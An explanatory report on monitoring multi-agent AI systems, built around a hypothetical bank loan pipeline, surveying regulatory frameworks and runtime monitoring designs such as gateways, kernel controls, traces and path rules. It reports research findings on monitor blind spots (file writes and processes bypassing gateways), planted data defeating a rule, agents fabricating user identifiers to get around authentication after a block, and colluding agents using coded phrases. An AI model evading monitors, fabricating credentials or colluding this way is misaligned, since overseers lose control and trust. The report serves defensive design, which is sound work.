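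MSD divides its agents into five levels of agency and applies stricter governance to the higher ones. It considers monitoring insufficient at the top levels, so it is building software at its AI gateway that enforces policy while agents run. It will enable the higher levels only once that software is in place. By default, agents in outside vendors' products may act only within those products.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced its first two coding assistants in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, and only on lower-risk systems and without access to MCP servers. During that phase, GovTech began to set up central logging and monitoring for wider use. Deploying agents before central monitoring is ready is defensible when they can do little damage, but it would be hard to defend for agents that make loan offers.

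These accounts describe how OCBC, MSD and GovTech designed their controls, but not how many faults the controls caught or missed, so readers cannot tell which design works best.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

The United States has no framework that covers agents in as much detail as Singapore's. NIST's main publication on monitoring, AI 800-4, surveys the problems that practitioners and researchers report and imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote it. They drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers and compared it with categories that three language models produced from the papers' abstracts. They then tested the draft in three workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into the revised categories, while the literature review grew to 87 papers.

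The acknowledgements list about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The attendance figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250. The discrepancy does not affect the categories, which would apply to the loan system roughly as follows.

| NIST category | What it measures | A check in the loan system |
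|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Compare recorded incomes with payslips |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Count identity tasks that never close |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency | Ask whether loan officers understand the risk explanations |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Look for instructions hidden in uploaded documents |
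| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal controls | Confirm that an identity result precedes every offer |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Compare refusal rates across groups over a year |

The survey has no separate category for messages between agents, though they would matter in several. The misread income, for example, is a functionality problem that passes through a message and may become a compliance problem. The survey comes closest to covering these messages under operational monitoring, where it describes the difficulty of combining logs from distributed systems. It cites research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the states of all agents at the same instant. The bank may therefore be unable to reconstruct exactly what the credit agent and the vendor's agent each had in memory at 10:14:03, even if both companies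 log everything.

NIST's method shows which problems people raised, but not how often they occur. Its literature search also stopped in June 2025, so the publication reflects less experience with groups of agents than its March 2026 date suggests. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor, and who should do it, as open questions, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also report visibility, privacy and cost as obstacles.

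CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative's early work included a CAISI request for public information on securing agents and a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre on how agents should identify themselves and receive authority. Neither document required anyone to monitor agents. The work on identity could still help monitoring considerably, since a log entry is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent made the request or on whose behalf.

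### Federal agencies and state laws

US federal agencies have binding monitoring requirements. Rao and colleagues cite memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems after deployment and have people review them periodically. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context.

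Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no fixed interval for the reviews and does not specifically address messages between agents. It also does not apply to a private bank's own lending. But a federal agency that used four agents to decide on applications for a government benefit would need a monitoring process that could detect when one began to misread documents.

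State laws on frontier AI regulate developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

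One kind of incident under the Californian law is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But neither state requires the developer to watch the messages in a customer's loan system, or places a monitoring duty on a bank that only uses the model. These laws address far greater harm than a wrongly approved loan of 8,000 euros.

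### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how, and when. It must also conduct internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. An annex lists controls, including some for operating and monitoring AI systems and recording event logs. The organisation must enable logging at least while a system is in use. It may omit a control if it justifies doing so.

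An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certificates normally run for three years, and the body conducts surveillance audits in between. Its auditors examine the management system and do not certify that any particular agent behaves well. The standard does not mention messages between agents, so a bank that logged only final lending decisions might satisfy the auditor if it could reasonably justify doing so. The bank's customers would then learn very little from the certificate about the messages between its agents.

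### Banks and brokers

Two financial texts are more immediately relevant to a bank in the European Union than any of the American ones. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination set supervisory expectations that national authorities and banks must make every effort to comply with. The guidelines call for banks that use new technology to grant credit to continuously monitor the model's performance, including the validity and quality of its output, and to fix problems promptly. This covers the credit agent's risk estimates and the decision agent's approvals. The guidelines do not mention agents, but a bank can hardly assess the quality of a risk estimate without checking the income it is based on.

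The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and sets binding rules for the security and continuity of financial firms' technology. Article 10 requires firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with several layers of control, defined alert thresholds and automatic alerts to incident response staff. Firms must submit their first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

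DORA covers agent traffic because it covers the firm's information systems in general. If an attacker hijacked the intake agent to alter case files, the bank's detection duty would clearly apply. It is less clear that the duty covers an accidental misreading of a payslip, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of information systems, and a model's ordinary mistake may not. The bank could therefore comply fully with DORA without detecting the error that matters most to the applicant.

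FINRA, which oversees US brokers, gives more specific advice on agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025). It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's system access and data handling, how to track its actions and decisions, where to involve people, and how to restrict its behaviour. FINRA says that the report creates no new legal obligations, but its existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The advice covers what each agent does and doesn't address monitoring the messages between agents separately.

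The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national securities regulators, published a supervisory toolkit in 2026. IOSCO cannot bind brokers or banks, so a monitoring practice from such a toolkit becomes a duty only when a national regulator writes it into a rule. Firms may be affected earlier if inspectors begin to ask about the practice.

### Medical devices

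Makers of medical devices have long had to monitor their products in use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to gather data on a device actively and systematically throughout its lifetime, much as Article 72 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They must update their safety reports at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for devices in the class below. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days.

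The regulation also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and create an unacceptable danger to patients. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not include an equivalent requirement. A similar rule for lending would require the bank to report a rise in misread payslips from, say, two to nine in a thousand, before anyone had established discrimination against a particular group.

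This kind of surveillance focuses on harm to patients. If one agent in a diagnostic product passed another the wrong age for a patient, the manufacturer would have to investigate once complaints or clinical data revealed a problem, but no rule requires it to inspect the message when the agent sends it. The US system has the same focus. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again.

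### Trading algorithms as a precedent

Financial markets already have detailed rules for supervising automated trading, and an incident at the US broker Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had no monitoring that would have made anyone act on them. It had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

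Since January 2018, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 16 requires these firms to monitor all algorithmic trading under their trading code in real time for signs of disorderly trading during the hours they send orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function must do this monitoring. The independent function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Real-time alerts must come within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible.

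Besides alerts, the system includes automatic controls that check each order's price, value and volume before it leaves the firm, and that limit how many messages the firm sends. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. A separate surveillance system checks for market manipulation and normally produces its alerts at the start of the next trading day. The firm must review that system at least once a year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases.

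Much of this would apply to the loan system. The bank could name an owner for each agent, appoint a second monitor who does not report to that owner, block offers above a set amount, and review its alerts every year. It could also divide its checks by urgency, as the trading rules do. The loan agents exchange about six messages in five seconds, so an offer could go out before an alert arrived. The bank therefore has to check offers before sending them.

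### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading order consists of a few defined fields, such as the instrument, price and quantity, and software can check each one against a limit. Agents may exchange free text, and whether a message is true often depends on facts outside it. A limit on monthly income strict enough to catch the misread payslip would also make the bank reject many honest applicants.

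Trading firms also receive evidence quickly, because prices, volumes and order rates are available within moments and a sudden change in any of them can trigger an alert. The bank's evidence on its approvals arrives much later. The trading venue also runs its own monitoring and can halt trading, whereas no outside body sees the bank's loan offers in real time, so the bank cannot count on anyone else to notice a fault in its agents.

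The largest difference is that the trading rules cover the orders a firm sends to the market, all of which pass through known connections, but do not require anyone to inspect the signals that parts of an algorithm send each other beforehand. Even this very strict regime is therefore a much weaker precedent for monitoring the messages that lead to an agent's actions than for real-time monitoring of the actions themselves, such as loan offers and requests to the credit bureau. A bank that copied it exactly would see the offer to the applicant within five seconds but would have no reason to question the income figure used to make it.

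Testing is also less reliable for language-model agents. The trading regulation requires firms to test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. These tests are useful because conventional trading software usually responds the same way to the same market data. A language model's responses vary, so the bank would need repeated tests to estimate how often the intake agent makes an error. Even if the agent did well, the bank would need to monitor it more than a trading firm would need to monitor a fixed set of rules it had tested.

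### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Force | What to watch | Who watches | How often | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Voluntary guidance | Agent behaviour, especially high-risk actions | The organisation using the agents | Continuously, with regular audits | Named, for tracing failures |
| NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues) | Voluntary; a survey | Six categories | Open question | Open question | No separate category |
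| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Performance and adverse effects of high-impact AI | The agency | Ongoing, with periodic human review | Not named |
| California SB 53 | Binding law | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | What the organisation selects, plus event logs | The organisation; outside auditors check | At planned times | Not named |
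| EBA loan guidelines | Supervisory expectation | Performance and output of credit models | The bank | Continuously | Not named |
| DORA | Binding law | Anomalous activity in information systems | The financial firm | Promptly enough to detect incidents | Not named |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Supervisory expectation | Agents' access, data handling and actions | The broker | No set interval | Agents named, their messages not |
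| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | Safety and performance in use | The manufacturer | Throughout the device's lifetime; safety reports every one or two years for higher-risk classes | Not named |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Binding law | Orders from trading algorithms | The trader and a separate risk function | In real time, with alerts within five seconds | Not named |

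## How agent-to-agent traffic is captured and checked

None of these frameworks explains how to check a message between two agents while the system is running. A monitor has to capture the message, link it to the other records of the same task and check it. If the message fails the check, the monitor raises an alert and intervenes. Later steps can't make up for a message the monitor never captured, so where it reads the traffic matters as much as the rules it applies.

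### One message on its way through a monitor

In the loan system, the intake agent asks the vendor's identity agent to verify an applicant. The request should contain her name and a photograph of her passport. Suppose the intake agent attaches her payslip as well.

The request must pass through a gateway to leave the bank. The gateway is a server that forwards traffic between the agents and other services. It holds the request and records the time, sender, receiver, A2A task number and attachments. It also reads the identifier that every message about this application carries, so the monitor can add the record to the right trace. One of the bank's rules allows an identity task to include only a name and one image, so the payslip breaks it. The monitor raises an alert with the rule, the application and the attachment. The gateway blocks the request and returns an error to the intake agent,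 which then sends the photograph alone.

This works because the check comes before the action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls this prospective evaluation. In retrospective evaluation, software reads the logs after the steps are complete, so the bank would have learned about the payslip only after the vendor received it. Retrospective checks are the only option when an operator does not control an agent's environment, as with the steps inside the vendor's identity agent.

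The same paper separates enforced from voluntary checking. If the intake agent's own code has to call the monitor, the agent may skip the call, but it cannot skip the check if its only route to the vendor runs through the gateway. Even then, the bank is assuming that the agent cannot write and run code that bypasses the gateway, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has proved this.

Refusing a message is a mild intervention. The monitor could also end the task, or add a step such as human approval and let the task continue. Ending every task would prevent all violations, but it would also stop the bank from making loans.

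### Where a monitor can read the traffic

The main observation points are the gateway, the agent's own software and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Programs normally go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action and identify which of them a control can check from each position.

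| Observation point | What it can read | What it misses | Paths it checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Full content of the requests that pass through it | Direct file operations, local programs, network connections that avoid it | 1 to 3 |
| Agent's own software | Tool name, arguments and, in some designs, the context of the session | Actions that do not start as a tool call, and processes that outlive one | 5 |
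| Kernel | File names, network addresses and the process responsible | Message content, the tool or task behind an action, work inside the agent's memory | Up to 13 |

The counts leave out paths that a control checks only in some configurations, as gateways and the agent's own software do with delegation to another agent. Five of the 15 paths, including direct file operations and background processes, are not checked by any control outside the kernel, so a bank cannot cover them by combining a gateway with checks in the agent's software.

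To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions on four of the paths. They replayed the actions without a language model, so every run was the same, and compared each control's decision records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. Before each run, the test software attempted a forbidden action and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up could have seemed unable to detect the actions.

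Together, a gateway and the agent software's permission checks covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which were direct network connections, new processes, file writes and access to credentials. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. It could check much more from the kernel, but a kernel control covers only the operations to which its makers have attached a check. These results suggest that both arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

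Some gaps can be closed without a monitor. In the same tests, a network filter stopped the two direct network actions by blocking all outgoing connections except those through the gateway. A bank could do the same for its three agents with modest effort.

In these tests, "checked" means only that a control evaluated the action. A gateway that read the summary with the wrong income and let it pass would count as having checked it.

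### Encrypted messages and shared storage

Agents normally encrypt their messages in transit, so a monitor that copies packets from the network can record addresses, times and sizes, but not the content. The encryption also covers the MCP header that names the tool, so only a monitor that can decrypt the traffic can read that header.

The sending agent's software can read a message before encrypting it, and the receiving agent's software can read it after decrypting it. A gateway can read the message if the sender's encrypted connection ends there and the gateway opens a new one to the receiver. The gateway then holds sensitive documents, such as passports and payslips, in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers. If the two agents also encrypt the content itself so that only the receiver can decrypt it, the gateway can read only the parts of the message outside that content.

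A basic kernel monitor records where an encrypted message went but not its contents. Some tools capture more. According to Toyoda and colleagues, AgentSight intercepts an agent's exchanges with its language model from outside the agent and correlates them with kernel events. Encryption is manageable for the loan system because the bank controls one end of every exchange its agents take part in and can capture messages there. It has no such access to messages between the vendor's agent and the vendor's suppliers.

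Shared storage is harder to monitor than encrypted messages. If the case folder is on an ordinary disk that several agents can open, the intake agent can save its summary there without sending anything through the gateway. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, file writes bypassed every control in a gateway or in the agent's software. A kernel monitor could record that the intake agent's process wrote the file and the credit agent's process opened it. That record would prove that an exchange took place, but not that the file contained an income figure of 5,200 euros.

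A better design puts the folder behind a tool server and gives the agents no other way to reach it. Saving and opening a summary then become requests that the gateway can read in full. But MCP also lets an agent read stored data as a "resource", which is not a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues, who did not test this path, argue that a gateway checks such a request only if it is set up to do so. The gateway might therefore record the intake agent saving the summary but miss the credit agent opening it.

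### Joining the records into a trace

If each of the day's 2,000 applications takes ten minutes, about 14 are open at any moment, so the bank cannot tell from timestamps alone which messages belong to the same application. Its software therefore creates a random trace identifier when an application arrives, and every agent passes it on with each request, for example in an HTTP header or in the metadata of an MCP message. Each step also gets its own number and records the number of the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry, the standard that IMDA suggests, works this way.

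Part of the trace for one application might look like this, with the same trace identifier in every record.

| Step | Caused by | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Intake agent | Reads the application |
| 2 | 1 | Gateway | Intake agent saves the summary, version 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Gateway | Intake agent opens an identity task |
| 4 | 1 | Decision agent | Learns that the file is complete |
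| 5 | 4 | Gateway | Decision agent calls the credit agent |
| 6 | 5 | Gateway | Credit agent opens the summary, version 1 |

The column of causes does not connect step 6 to step 2. The credit agent opened the summary in response to a call from the decision agent, not because the intake agent had saved it. To trace the wrong income to its source, a reviewer also needs the file's name and version. A trace that records only calls between agents can therefore miss how data moved through shared storage, even if it includes every call.

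Ordinary software should attach the identifier, since a language model might omit it or copy it wrongly. Toyoda and colleagues also required controls to repeat the identifier from the message rather than take it from their settings, so that the test could detect an invented identifier. Kernel records carry no identifier, so in the tests the software matched them to actions by the file or address involved. In a bank, this works only if every application has its own folder.

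The trace may break at the vendor. The identity agent can return the bank's identifier with its result, and the bank can use the A2A task number to match its own records to any the vendor later provides. Even when records are linked, detecting alterations requires tamper-evident storage.

The checks determine what else each record must contain. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, propose twelve fields:

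- the time, actor, tool and action
- the object, recipient and source
- an approval number and a session number
- the state before and after the event
- a trust domain, meaning how far to trust the place a value came from

They derived this list from recordings of single agents. For several agents, the bank would need to add the step that caused each event.

### Rules on single events

The simplest check applies a fixed rule to one event. For example, only the decision agent may send offers, no offer may exceed 50,000 euros, and an identity task may contain one image. Ordinary access control is also this kind of check, since it depends only on which agent is acting and what type of action it proposes. These rules run quickly, and an auditor who applies one to the same event gets the same result. Some can run before a task starts, such as a check that nobody has changed the agent since the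 bank registered it.

These rules miss many harmful events that look normal on their own, such as the offer based on the wrong income.

### Rules on a whole path

A path rule takes earlier events into account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines it as a function of the acting agent, its path so far, its proposed next action and a shared state that holds facts from all the agents. The function returns a number from 0 (no violation) to 1 (certain violation), though in practice most path rules return only 0 or 1. One such rule is "No offer before the identity task has closed with a match."

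The monitor can keep a few facts about each task, such as "identity confirmed: yes", and update them as events arrive, so it does not have to reread the whole path at every step.

If several rules apply, the paper combines their results p₁, p₂ and so on into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two rules with results of 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The paper describes this as the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the violations are independent. Two rules that respond to the same risk would count it twice, so a bank with many overlapping rules should expect inflated scores.

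### A path rule worked in full

Suppose an applicant uploads a hospital letter as proof of her address, and the letter mentions her treatment. The bank does not want health details to influence credit decisions, so they must not reach the credit agent. Each of the following transfers is allowed on its own. The intake agent may receive the letter and send it to the identity agent, which needs it to verify the address. In this version of the system, the identity agent may then send the credit agent a short note about the address, so that the request to the credit bureau is accurate.

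For each trace, the monitor keeps a set H of the agents that may hold health details. A message is "clean" if it contains only fixed fields that the bank has approved for that sender and receiver, such as name, address and "match: yes". The rule has four parts:

- At the start of a trace, H is empty.
- If an agent receives an item with the label "health" from the applicant, add that agent to H.
- If an agent X in H sends an agent Y a message that is not clean, add Y to H.
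- Before delivering a message from X to the credit agent, block it if X is in H and the message is not clean.

The same rule applies to files. The credit agent may open the intake agent's summary only if the summary consists of approved fields, such as income, employer and debts.

| Step | Event | Check on the single message | H after the step | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant sends the letter to the intake agent | Pass | Intake | Pass |
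| 2 | Intake agent sends the letter to the identity agent | Pass | Intake, identity | Pass |
| 3 | Identity agent proposes a note to the credit agent: "Address confirmed by letter from ward 4B" | Pass | Intake, identity | Block |

At step 3, a check on this message alone can use only the sender, the receiver and the note. The bank allows notes between these two agents, and the note contains no diagnosis that a filter for medical words would find. The path rule blocks the note because the identity agent received the letter at step 2. In the terms of *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, H is part of the shared state, and the function returns 1 for the proposed delivery.

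The bank could forbid one of the hops instead of using the path rule. But then either it could not verify an address from a letter, or the credit agent would lose the address notes for all applicants, most of whom never send health details.

The path rule would also block a harmless note from the identity agent, because the bank cannot see which parts of the letter that agent used. The agent would then have to resend the result in the approved fields. If the hospital letter isn't labelled as containing health details, H stays empty and the note goes through. Health details could also pass through an approved field, for example in an address such as "care of St Anna Hospice", and colluding agents could deliberately hide information in such fields.

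This rule is based on an information barrier in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that keeps confidential deal data on the advisory side of a financial firm away from its trading side. The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often such rules catch violations or block legitimate work.

### What formal rules caught in recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues provide some of that evidence for single agents. They wrote rules in a formal logic that can express conditions on earlier events and elapsed time, then checked existing recordings against those rules. One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can misdirect an agent that handles email, payments and similar tasks. Another came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

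Five general rules required approval before risky actions, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out. On AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, a recall (the share of real violations flagged) of 70.1%. On STAC, they flagged the final harmful action in 71.8% of the attacks. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, a false-positive rate of 29.3%. If the bank had the same rate, it would get alerts on about 586 of 2,000 harmless applications a day. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking actions.

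The result is weaker evidence about path rules than it appears, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. Each run has only one user message, at the start. The condition "earlier approval" therefore never held, and the rules only flagged risky types of action. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done equally well. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A bank that wants path rules to do more than a keyword list therefore has to record approvals as events.

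A rule that allowed payments only to people or companies that had already appeared in the account data was more precise than flagging every payment. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but recall also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

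The history was also open to attack. The researchers planted one line that looked like an entry in the account data, which made the attacker appear to be a known payee. This defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and recall and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controlled the account system could still defeat the new rule. In the loan system, similarly, the line "identity confirmed" in a document should not count as a result of the identity task.

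A flag also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. At least one of the five general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. In that 17.7%, a monitor that checks calls before they execute could still stop the harm, but one that reads logs afterward could not.

### Prediction and anomaly detection

Statistical checks use past runs to judge the current one. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it. If the identity agent's notes are usually two lines long, the detector would flag a 40-page note even though nobody wrote a rule about length. It would miss the misread income because the figure is plausible.

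A predictive monitor estimates how likely a defined bad outcome is, given the current situation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts. It counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another, and uses those counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. Suppose applicants corrected their income after the credit assessment in 100 past loan cases, and the bank sent an offer based on the old figure in 14 of them. The probability of staying safe after such a correction would be 0.86, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene before the offer was written.

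They tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, 40.63% of runs ended unsafely and the agent completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe runs fell to 14.07% and completed tasks to 47.74%. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, at the same threshold, unsafe runs fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. Stopping an agent would be less disruptive at a bank than in a household, because the bank can pass a held application to a loan officer.

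The other test used a driving simulator with no language model in its software. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, though in one scenario it warned only 0.01 seconds before. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a stricter threshold that also flagged every safe drive, so that figure is misleading without the false-positive rate.

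Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. They calculated that a formal guarantee on the accuracy of the household models would require at least 530. The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. In the health example, "the identity agent has received health details" would have to be one of those facts, because otherwise the monitor could not tell a risky note from an ordinary one.

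### A second model that reads the messages

Some violations depend on what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five general rules on R-Judge, a set of agent records that includes many privacy leaks and much unsafe advice. The rules flagged only 71 of 301 unsafe records, along with 44 of 270 safe ones. A second language model could recognise that "ward 4B" in a message refers to a hospital and supply the health label that the path rule needs.

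The evidence for such readers is limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. In one study, models that checked plans for household tasks caught up to 90% of the errors, and in the best results everything they flagged was an error. The reviewers rate that study as having a high risk of bias. They also report that LlamaFirewall, a system in use at Meta, cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. LlamaFirewall combines a model that audits the agent's reasoning with an attack detector and a code scanner, so the figure does not show how much the auditing model contributed.

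A second model may also give different answers about the same message, so *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* requires the rules to be deterministic and treats a call to a judging model as one more step in the path. The monitor records the model's answer and a fixed rule determines what happens next, so an auditor can at least reproduce the decision from the recorded answer. Planted text that misdirects the intake agent might also cause the second model to classify the message as harmless.

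### Delay, and what agents do after a block

Checking a message before execution delays it. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found that only AgentSpec's developers had quantified its overhead in milliseconds. They list ProbGuard among the five without figures, but the current version of its paper reports about 100 milliseconds for driving and under 50 for the household agent, so the number without figures should now be four. The household figure depends on calculating the probabilities in advance, because calculating them afresh took 430 milliseconds on average. None of the 38 studies reports how much longer a whole task takes.

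If a loan application took 50 messages, a 50-millisecond delay on each would add 2.5 seconds, which few applicants would mind. A second model that took two seconds per message would add 100 seconds. A sensible setup would therefore run the fixed rules on every message and use the second model only for messages with free text or uploaded documents.

Blocking can also cause new problems. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they made up user identifiers to get past authentication or reached the same goal by another unsafe route. The study used two fairly small models and nobody has repeated it, so the reviewers give this finding their lowest grade for certainty. Even so, it supports a precaution for the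 bank, which should follow a block by offering the agent a permitted way to continue, as the gateway did by requesting only the photograph, or by passing the case to a person.

### Tests on one agent and on several

All the new measurements in these papers come from one agent at a time. Toyoda and colleagues assumed a single agent and did not test delegation. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings of single agents, and Wang and colleagues monitored one household agent and one simulated car. None of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared by safety topic had been fully evaluated on several agents. AgentProof partly addressed this topic, but it examines a workflow's plan before deployment, not the messages sent during operation.

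One monitor, Maris, does target systems of several agents. According to Kekatos and colleagues, it runs inside the agents' software and enforces privacy rules written in the same formal logic. Its developers tested it on three of their own applications with 20 artificial queries each, too few to estimate recall or a false-positive rate for a bank.

Toyoda and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to several agents because an operator can attach a control to each one. This is plausible for capturing messages, since a gateway reads the same request whichever agent sends it. It does not work for the health rule. If the intake, identity and credit agents had separate monitors with no shared record, each monitor would approve the hop it checked, and the note about ward 4B would reach the credit agent.

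## Failures that appear only between agents

The case for monitoring the exchange between agents generalises from examples such as the note about ward 4B. Its premises are that some harms arise from the way agents interact, and that these harms can leave every agent's own record looking normal. If both are true, a company that monitors its agents one by one will miss some harms, however carefully it does so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, argues that nobody can reliably catch such failures by monitoring agents individually, because the fault lies in the interactions. The framework is an analysis rather than an experiment, so the evidence for the premises has to come from elsewhere.

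### Three failures in the loan system

An error that spreads starts in one agent, and the others pass it on while doing their own jobs correctly. With the misread payslip, for example, the credit and decision agents make no mistakes of their own but use the intake agent's wrong figure.

In an unintended interaction, no agent makes a mistake and their goals are compatible, but together they produce a result the operator does not want. Suppose the bank wants a 10% safety margin deducted from irregular incomes and requires at least 2,000 euros a month for a certain loan. A freelance translator earns 2,500 euros a month on average. The intake agent deducts 10% and records 2,250. The credit agent sees that the income is irregular and deducts another 10%, which leaves 2,025. The decision agent does the same, arrives at 1,822.50 and refuses the loan, although a single deduction would have left her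 above the minimum.

Collusion is harder to define. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by behaviour. Two or more agents collude if they communicate, directly or through others, and each then takes an action that the operator considers harmful. The definition does not require secrecy or intent, since it is unclear whether language models have consistent wishes. Ideally it would also require that the communication caused the harmful action, but testing that means rerunning the episode without the messages, which is often impossible.

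Suppose the bank regularly retrains the intake and credit agents and rewards both when an application ends in a loan. Over several months, the intake agent starts describing borderline applicants as having "a settled household", and the credit agent starts giving applicants with that description a lower risk estimate. The phrase is harmless and each estimate is plausible, but the bank ends up making loans that its rules should have excluded.

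The three failures need different repairs. The bank can fix the misread payslip by improving the intake agent. To help the translator, the bank has to decide which agent applies the margin and tell the other two not to, because improving any one agent would not be enough. In the collusion case, the bank would have to change the reward as well as the agents, or a similar signal could develop again.

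### Whether each agent's own record looks normal

The second premise is only partly true for an error that spreads. The credit agent's and decision agent's records look normal, but the intake agent's record includes both the payslip and the wrong summary. Agent-by-agent monitoring would find the error if it compared the two.

The premise holds better for unintended interactions. Each of the translator's three deductions matches the one the bank asked for, so only someone who sees all three can tell that there are too many.

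Evidence of such failures also predates language models. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) describes teams of software agents that came to disagree about which plan they were carrying out. Each agent assumed the others were coordinating with it because it had received no message to the contrary. The agents involved did not detect the failure in any of the reported cases. The same could happen in the loan system if an applicant withdrew and the intake agent closed the file without telling the decision agent, which then sent her an offer. An unsent message leaves no entry in any log, so a monitor needs information about which messages are due.

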